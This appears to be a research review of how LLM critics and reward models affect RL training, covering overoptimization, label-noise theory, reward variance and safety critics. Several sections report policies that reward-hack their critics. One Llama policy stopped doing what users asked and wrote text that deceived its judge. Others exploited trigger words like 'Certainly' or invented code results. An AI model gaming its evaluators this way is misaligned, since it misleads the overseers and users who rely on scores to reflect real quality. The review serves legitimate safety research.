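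Whether a critic has been trained to judge also matters. Guo and colleagues only prompted their critics, so a small model had to understand the instructions, ignore the order of the answers and work out what people want from a summary. Tao and Li used human labels to train their small critics in these skills, which may have removed most of the disadvantage of being small. They needed surprisingly few labels. When they cut the critic's share of the data to a sixteenth, or about 6,000 human labels, the policy scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for a policy trained only on human labels.

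Such a critic may not do equally well in online DPO, where the answers change as the policy learns. Tao and Li's critics labelled a fixed set of replies from the same source as the ones they had trained on. In a similar experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on PaLM 2 Large's labels for existing answers, then used it in place of PaLM 2 Large for online DPO. The resulting policy won less than 30 percent of comparisons with the policy that had learned directly from PaLM 2 Large.

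## Experiments with long reinforcement learning against a critic

A critic that is good enough to label a fixed set of pairs can still fail in reinforcement learning, where it has to score the policy's new answers for hundreds of steps.

### How a rare mistake can take over a run

Suppose a critic judges well except that it always overrates one odd kind of answer, which the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues tested their critics on 738 examples, and a test of that size would have only a 7 percent chance of including such an answer. A GRPO run with 300 steps and 256 answers per step would produce about eight of them, even if training never made them more common.

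But training makes these odd answers more common. If one scores 9 and the other seven answers in its group score 5, its advantage is +2.65 and theirs is −0.38. Because GRPO scales up small gaps, a score of 5.1 would produce the same advantages. Each odd answer therefore pushes the policy strongly towards similar answers, which then appear in more groups. In a fixed set of preference pairs, one such answer in 10,000 would hardly matter.

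Random errors don't build up in this way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the critic's score J for an answer y to a prompt x as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the critic's bias and ε is random noise. The policy can learn to write answers with the features that B rewards, such as length or flattery, but it can't learn to write answers with favourable noise, because the noise doesn't depend on anything in the answer. In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in the average value of B during training.

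*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In one study, a policy with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test even though the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. Llama 3.1 8B tolerated random errors less well and collapsed with only 30 percent of the rewards reversed.

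A critic's error rate can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. They also cite a direct comparison of checker sizes in training, where the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict well which flaw a policy exploits first by multiplying how often the policy produces each flaw by how often the critic accepts it. The critic's ordinary accuracy predicted it poorly.

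### The first measurements of overoptimization

Researchers had often seen policies get worse after too much training against a reward model, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect systematically. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used the judgments of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers with the large one.

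The large model's score, called the gold score, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the trained policy and its starting point. With d as the square root of this divergence, a simple formula fitted the gold score R in reinforcement learning:

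$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Reward models of different sizes had nearly the same α, but β was smaller for larger models. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives a peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd*. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to a distance of 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. A larger reward model therefore allows longer training and a better final policy, but the gold score eventually falls whenever β is above zero.

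Policy size made little difference, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly identical. They also found that penalizing that distance worked no better than stopping training earlier.

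Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and continue to reward length after extra length has stopped helping. Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. With equal variance in true quality and noise, half of any increase in the score would, on average, reflect better quality.

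*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Training on a fixed set of labels can therefore still lead to overoptimization if it goes on long enough. The 2022 experiment did not establish whether the pattern would hold for critics that can reason about an answer before scoring it.

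### Larger critics and reasoning critics

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, repeated the design in March 2026 with language models as critics. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as critics to reproduce its scores. Some critics gave a score immediately, while others reasoned before scoring. They trained the reasoning critics first to imitate the judge's written reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning that gave a higher reward the closer a critic's score came to the judge's.

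Three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, all already tuned as assistants) then trained against these critics for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. During training, the gold-standard judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With critics that didn't reason, the results resembled those of 2022. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own critic, while the gold-standard judge's scores rose and then dropped. Larger critics generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but even the 14B critic didn't prevent it. Neither did penalties for drifting from the starting point, at four strengths.

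With the 4B and 8B reasoning critics, the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising. The table compares the main types of critic. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it penalizes small differences between scores less than large ones.

| Critic | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Gold-standard score in long training |
|---|---|---|
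| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.72 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | Reaches a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | Reaches a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.10 | Stays low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Stays low |

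On fixed answers, the 14B critic agreed with the gold-standard judge better than the 4B reasoning critic did, but only the 4B critic led to high scores in a long run, so agreement would have predicted the wrong winner. With rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the gold-standard judge wrote for each prompt, the 14B critic had the highest agreement in the table but was still open to reward hacking.

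The critics that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold-standard judge's reasoning, failed in much the same way as critics that didn't reason. An ordinary Qwen3 4B used as a reasoning critic without this training brought little improvement. A trained 1.7B reasoning critic reduced the drop in scores but didn't prevent it.

Critics that reasoned at greater length produced better policies on average. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B critic on the judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The critics wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Policies trained with the low-effort critic showed the most severe reward hacking. The medium-effort critic produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were still worse than those trained with the high-effort critic.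 Because agreement rose with effort, it is unclear whether longer reasoning made the critics harder to exploit or just more accurate. The reasoning also took a lot of compute, with the critic occupying as many GPUs as the policy.

### High scores from answers that deceived the judge

Liu and colleagues then checked by hand more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning critic. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and consistently wrote text that misled the gold-standard judge into giving it high scores. The judge's instructions already told it to give very poor marks to answers designed to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions failed.

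The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues used a reasoning critic that compared answers in pairs. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 and 86.8. Its scores also came from misleading text. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

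In the table above, the reasoning critics were better at training policies that the gold-standard judge would score highly, which was the stated aim, but these findings show that the Llama policy's scores no longer measured quality. One possible explanation is that a critic trained on the judge's reasoning also acquired the judge's weaknesses, so a policy that exploited the critic would also get undeserved high scores from the judge. The other critics may have had weaknesses that the judge didn't share, which would explain why critics trained without the judge's reasoning led to low scores. The Llama policy's score improved slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so some of the early improvement may have been real, but without human ratings it is impossible to say how much.

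The experiment also shows a weakness in the usual test for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes that test as grading the policy throughout training with both its critic and a stronger judge from another model family, and checking whether the gap between their scores grows. A judge that is too harsh by a constant amount doesn't affect whether the gap grows. But if both models overrate the policy's outputs in the same way, the gap stays small while quality falls.

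### A weak and a strong critic with the same rubrics

A panel of judges from several model families is harder to deceive than one judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study at Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare two critics. Each critic judged whether an answer met the rubric for its prompt, one criterion at a time. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5 7B, on medical or scientific questions with either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b as the critic, keeping everything else the same.

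Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the critic had newly credited the policy with satisfying and counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent with GPT-4o mini as the critic but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with gpt-oss-120b. On science questions, it rose from 63 to 75 percent with GPT-4o mini and stayed between 19 and 28 percent with gpt-oss-120b. By the end of the GPT-4o mini runs, the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent new gains.

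The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. A developer using the weak critic would have done better to stop early, but would not have seen this from the critic's own scores, which kept rising.

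A test before training would have shown which critic was better but not how much the difference would matter. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria and gpt-oss-120b 4.8 percent, about a twofold difference. On science questions, the difference was less than fourfold. During training, the weak critic gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. The first comparison used a majority vote of the panel and the second required all three to agree, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Both critics made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

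Policy size again seemed to matter little. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o mini and 14B and 32B policies, the share of wrong credits started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, as it had for the 7B policy.

The strong critic did not make up for missing criteria in the rubrics. Judges who applied the rubrics preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model, but those who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded.

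The strong critic here is the same gpt-oss-120b that the Llama policy deceived in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The HealthBench results stop several hundred steps before the point where that policy's score began to rise sharply, so the good results with gpt-oss-120b may not hold in a much longer run. The two experiments also used different policies and instructions, and scoring narrow criteria may leave less room for deception than giving a single overall score.

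### Mathematics problems with known answers

Experiments on arithmetic problems don't need a gold-standard judge, because the policy's answers can be checked against known ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The critic saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution's final answer was correct. The policy's reward was based on the probability the critic gave to "Yes". The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that had been through a short round of SFT. The critics were ordinary instruction-tuned models that gave their verdicts without reasoning.

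The smaller policy could solve 33 percent of 200 test problems before this training. The table shows the results of training it against each of seven critics. The AUC measures how well each critic separated correct solutions from wrong ones at the start of training.

| Critic | AUC | Accuracy after 150 steps | Solutions the critic accepts, before and after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
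| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.09 | 68% → 100% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.25 | 57% → 91% | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.33 | 47% → 58% | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.11 | 60% → 91% | 0.834 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.30 | 60% → 88% | 0.673 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.02 | 62% → 100% | 0.989 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.21 | 59% → 94% | 0.853 |

With the weakest critics, the policy lost most of its arithmetic ability while its critic began accepting nearly everything. The 7B Qwen critic prevented this decline but brought no lasting improvement.

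The fooled fraction is a measure of false positives, meaning wrong solutions that the critic accepts. Wang first set a threshold for each combination of critic and policy so that the critic accepted 80 percent of correct solutions at the start. With FPR as the share of wrong solutions above this threshold and FPR₀ as its starting value, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

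The value h is 0 if the critic accepts wrong solutions no more often than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 3B Qwen critic accepted 26.5 percent of the small policy's wrong solutions at the start and about 86 percent in steps 101 to 150, so h was about 0.81. Subtracting the starting value prevents a critic's original errors from counting as reward hacking.

The false positives were fluent, confidently worded solutions that used no special trick and contained ordinary mistakes, most often a wrong plan for the problem. In one that the 7B Qwen critic accepted, every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. A critic can therefore ruin a run just because it can't reliably tell a correct solution from one that is only plausible.

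A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the solutions sampled during training rose for a while with nearly every critic. Wang checked four of these cases and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer they were already most likely to give. When they were limited to that answer on new problems, their accuracy had hardly changed.

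### What the gold-reward control adds

To check whether the training method caused the flat results with the 7B Qwen critic, Wang repeated the runs with the correct answers as the reward and tested the policies on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 9.6. With the 7B Qwen critic, the same policy had ended exactly where it began, at 61 percent, so the critic seems to have prevented some learning.

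With rewards based on the correct answers, the 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. Even a perfect critic would therefore have produced no detectable improvement in 150 steps, so the lack of improvement can't be attributed to the 7B critic. The falls to 9 and 25 percent with the smaller Qwen critics can be attributed to those critics, because accuracy didn't fall like that with correct rewards. For this policy, the better critic prevented a large fall in accuracy but produced no detectable gain. The control had two runs per policy, and longer training might have helped the 0.5B policy too.

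### Critic ability or the capability gap

Wang's experiment tested 12 combinations of critic and policy. Across these, Spearman's rank correlation between the critic's AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better critics tended to be fooled less. Within each model family, the larger critic was fooled less than the smaller one, but size did not predict the fooled fraction well across families. The three critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

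Another possibility is that the capability gap matters more than the critic's ability, so that a critic works well as long as it is far enough ahead of the policy. Wang measured the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{policy accuracy}), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

There were only two policies, so the second term has only two values, about −0.71 for the small policy and 0.45 for the larger one. Within either policy, ranking the critics by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. Only comparisons between the policies can separate the two explanations, and the 12 cells contain too few. The fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap, weaker than with AUC, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero. The cells also share critics and policies, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.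 A better test would need several more policies of different ability.

Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance count against the gap explanation. In one of them, the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen critic had a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5B policy with the 7B critic had a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined how fast a policy learns to fool its critic, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy. Instead, the 3B critic's fooled fraction passed one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B critic.

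Wang's results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose critics' agreement scores did not predict well how useful they were in training. But the two sets of critics were very different. Wang's had no training as judges and differed widely in ability, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89. Liu and colleagues had trained theirs to match one judge, which brought their scores close together, and only some of them reasoned. A fixed test can probably identify a very poor critic but not rank several good ones, especially if they work in different ways.

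### Replacing a safety critic

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) varied the critic in safety training, where an overrated answer may be harmful. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability of a fixed label, such as "harmful", instead of text. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 300 steps, and its reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus the critic's probability that the response was harmful. Two further runs used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, instead of Jev.

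The two critics had looked almost equally good on human-labelled responses. When each could leave its least certain 19.4 percent of verdicts undecided, Jev judged 11.2 percent of harmful responses safe and WildGuard judged 12.4 percent safe.

During training, Lee and colleagues measured passed harm, the share of all responses to harmful prompts that a reference judge labeled harmful but the critic passed as safe with high confidence. They used two reference judges, neither of which contributed to the reward. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299.

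| Critic and run | Passed harm according to Qwen3Guard | Passed harm according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, first run | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev, second run | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| WildGuard, first run | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, second run | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

With Jev, both reference judges, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3Guard, found that the critic's confident mistakes became rarer. With WildGuard, gpt-oss-120b found that they became more common and more than doubled in the first run. The increase in the first run is the only statistically significant change in the WildGuard runs, and Qwen3Guard found hardly any change in either run. The judges disagreed mainly about responses that combined a refusal with the requested content.

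This suggests but does not prove that WildGuard is the worse critic. No person checked the WildGuard responses. Two people reviewed a sample from other runs with Jev and found that the reference judges had overstated the number of harmful responses Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine. The two critics also had different thresholds for a confident verdict, so the trends are more comparable than the levels. Judged by HarmBench alone, a standard set of harmful requests, WildGuard was at least as good a critic as Jev. The original model complied 28.7 percent of the time. After training, the rates were 4.0 and 15.3 percent in the two Jev runs and 4.0 and 6.3 percent in the two WildGuard runs.

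Passed harm increased most clearly when Lee and colleagues kept Jev as the critic but rounded its probability to a pass or fail reward. According to Qwen3Guard, passed harm rose from 2.41 to 3.93 percent in one run and from 2.00 to 3.74 percent in the other.

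## What theory and reward-model comparisons say about critic accuracy

Training experiments so far have produced conflicting results on how much a better critic helps, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why. With theoretical models, researchers can vary one factor at a time. If their assumptions hold, these models show how much a labelling error affects training and how even a perfectly accurate critic can fail to improve a policy. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by training policies against many reward models of known accuracy.

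### The cost of a random error

Suppose people would prefer Answer A to Answer B with probability q, and a critic reproduces their choices but flips each label at random with probability e. A label favours A if people prefer A and the critic doesn't flip the label, or if they prefer B and it does. The probability of a label for A is therefore

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

If clean labels favour answer A with probability q = 0.9 and the critic flips each label with probability e = 0.2, the noisy labels favour A with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two answers' hidden scores equals the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which fall from 2.20 with clean labels to 1.05 with noisy ones. The DPO margin m approaches the log-odds of the labels, so the policy still prefers A but learns less than half of the true difference.

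Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how many more labels a developer needs to make up for such errors. They changed the DPO loss so that the flips cancel on average:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w, y_l) - e\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here L(y_w, y_l) is the ordinary DPO loss for the critic's label, and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss for the reversed label. With this correction, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean ones. This is because flipping shrinks the labels' average lean towards the better answer by a factor of 1 − 2e but doesn't shrink their random scatter. Averaging over n labels reduces the scatter only by a factor of √n, so n has to grow by the square of the factor by which the lean shrank.

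| Flip rate e | Apparent preference when q = 0.9 | Log-odds | Labels needed, relative to a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |

Lowering a critic's error rate from 40 to 30 percent cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of four, while lowering it from 20 to 10 percent cuts that number by a factor of only 1.8. If the critic with a 10 percent error rate costs ten times as much per label, buying more labels from the one with a 20 percent error rate is cheaper, as long as new prompts and answers cost little.

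Without the correction, the margin approaches 1.05 instead of 2.20 as labels are added. A developer can partly make up for this by lowering β, the strength of the pull towards the reference model. With a margin of 1.05, the gap between the two log-ratios is 10.5 if β is 0.1 and 21 if β is 0.05, which is close to the 22 that clean labels would give at a β of 0.1. But flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so no single β is right for every pair.

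Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40 percent of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored the resulting reviews 0.88 on average after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after corrected DPO, the same as with clean labels. With PPO, the averages were 0.78 without the correction, 0.94 with it and 0.99 with clean labels. However, this is an easy task, and the theory behind the factor assumes a simplified policy and a known flip rate that is the same for every pair.

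According to Gupta and Joshi, when a critic accepts or rejects single answers, its errors reduce the useful signal to a fraction J = 1 − FPR − FNR, where FPR is the share of wrong answers it accepts and FNR is the share of right answers it rejects. One language-model checker in their survey accepted 33.6 percent of wrong mathematics solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so about half the signal remained.

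In theory, the policy improves whenever J is positive. In one code-generation experiment with J at 0.3, policies did improve, but the type of error affected how much. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for an error-free checker. The theory also fails to predict the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B when 30 percent of its rewards were reversed. J was 0.4, so learning should only have slowed.

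### Errors that more data doesn't remove

The calculation changes if the errors follow a pattern. A critic might judge 80 percent of pairs correctly but always pick the longer answer on the other 20 percent, where the shorter one is better. It has the same overall accuracy as a critic that flips 20 percent of its labels at random. But the first critic's flip rate on the affected pairs is 1, so a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.1 and the log-odds go from +2.20 to −2.20. With more labels, the policy learns this wrong preference more precisely.

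Adding critics may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added different kinds of errors to an otherwise perfect checker, then used it to train Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 3 7B to add and subtract decimal numbers by reinforcement learning. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. The same happened when the checker rejected every correct answer that used a certain formatting mark, because the policy stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

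Training suffered lasting harm when the checker accepted wrong answers that fit a pattern. In a run where it accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, so nearly all answers got the same reward and progress stopped. In another run, the checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent instead of 85.6. The collapse to 0.6 percent that Gupta and Joshi describe came from rewarding the word "python", which led the policy to write imitation computer code with an invented result. The damage depended on whether the rewarded habit interfered with the arithmetic.

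A checker with a higher error rate could still be the better one to train against. One checker accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct value, and another accepted them on only one side. The two-sided checker made more errors, but training against it plateaued, while training against the one-sided checker collapsed.

### Good answers that the policy never produces

Sharma and colleagues used a simulated bandit to show the limits of perfect labels. A bandit is a simple decision problem with a fixed set of actions that each bring a reward. Its 100 actions stand for the possible answers to one prompt, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student mostly around the 40th.

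In the imitation condition, a policy learned from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. In the feedback condition, the student drew 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the true reward determined every label, so the critic could not have been better. Sharma and colleagues fitted a reward function r to these labels and calculated the best policy for it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

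Feedback improved the student, but imitation of the teacher still earned a higher average reward.

Suppose the student picks a mediocre action one time in ten and an excellent one once in a billion, and the excellent action scores 1 point higher. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the excellent action's probability relative to the mediocre one's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The excellent action started out 100 million times less likely, so it is still about 4,500 times less likely after training. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score.

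Halving β would square the factor to about 490 million and make the excellent action the more likely of the two. But the 500,000 pairs contain a million draws, which have only about one chance in a thousand of including this action, so its fitted score is a guess. Sharma and colleagues warn that a lower β gives the policy more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the fitted rewards.

Imitation is limited differently because the student copies the teacher's worse choices along with the better ones. Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to outperform imitation once the student's samples include actions above the 80th percentile, since feedback can then train the student to favor the best of them.

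The bandit probably overstates the problem for language models. Its actions are independent, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, a policy trained on answers with two or three sections later wrote answers with dozens. The bandit's student also drew its pairs only once, while a policy in online training keeps drawing new answers as it improves.

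Evidence from reinforcement learning on mathematics supports a milder version of the same idea. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at several points during its pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised pass@32, so the model came to solve some problems that it had not solved in 32 attempts before.

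Coverage and label errors also combine to affect how many labels are needed. In the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, that number is proportional to κ/(1 − 2e)², where κ compares the variety of answers that a trained policy might give with the variety in the starting policy's answers. If the starting answers never differ in some relevant respect, κ is infinite, and reducing e cannot make up for it.

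### Scores that are too close together

If a policy solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts, a GRPO group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer only 7.7 percent of the time. In all other groups, a perfect critic gives eight identical scores, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the general form of this problem. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over answers from the current policy. For two independent answers y and y′, it is

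$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them. The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem holds both for the score used in training and for true quality.

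Here is a small example with four equally likely answers:

| Answer | True quality | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.2 |

Critic 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while Critic 2 confuses B and C but ranks the other five correctly. But the variance is 0.0005 with Critic 1 and 0.05 with Critic 2, so the minimum training time is 4.6 times as long with Critic 1. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable parameter per answer, Critic 2 would at first raise true quality eight times as fast as Critic 1.

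Multiplying Critic 1's scores by ten would fix this example, but it would not help with a critic that gives very different scores to answers the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to those it does. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, so the differences they found are of this second kind. GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group should make small score gaps less of a problem, but it also magnifies noise.

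Reward variance also explains why no reward model is best for every policy. Suppose two answers are excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and almost never the second will improve quickly with the first reward model and extremely slowly with the other. The result is reversed for a policy with the opposite habits. Razin and colleagues proved this for policies of equal initial quality, so the difference does not come from one policy being stronger. Similarly, a strict critic that fails every answer from a weak policy gives it nothing to learn from, even if every answer deserves to fail.

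### Testing the effect of reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also built a reward that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows some of the rewards they used.

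| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
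| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, the policy improved faster with one of the learned reward models than with the true reward. In longer runs, though, true quality stopped rising sooner with a learned reward model than with the true reward, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

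After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

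High reward variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The least accurate of the four on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward. Variance determines how fast the policy changes, while accuracy has more to do with whether those changes raise true reward.

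### Errors that speed up training

A year later, members of the same group showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) that some scoring mistakes help. They consider a prompt with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8 and many bad answers worth −1. In their simplified policy, the push on an answer at each moment is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward.

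Suppose the policy writes the excellent answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 20 percent and bad ones 79 percent. Its average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The push toward the excellent answer is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the push toward the mediocre one is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17 times as strong. Soon the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so the average reward is close to 0.8 and hardly any push remains. Shang and colleagues proved that the policy can stay stuck there for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

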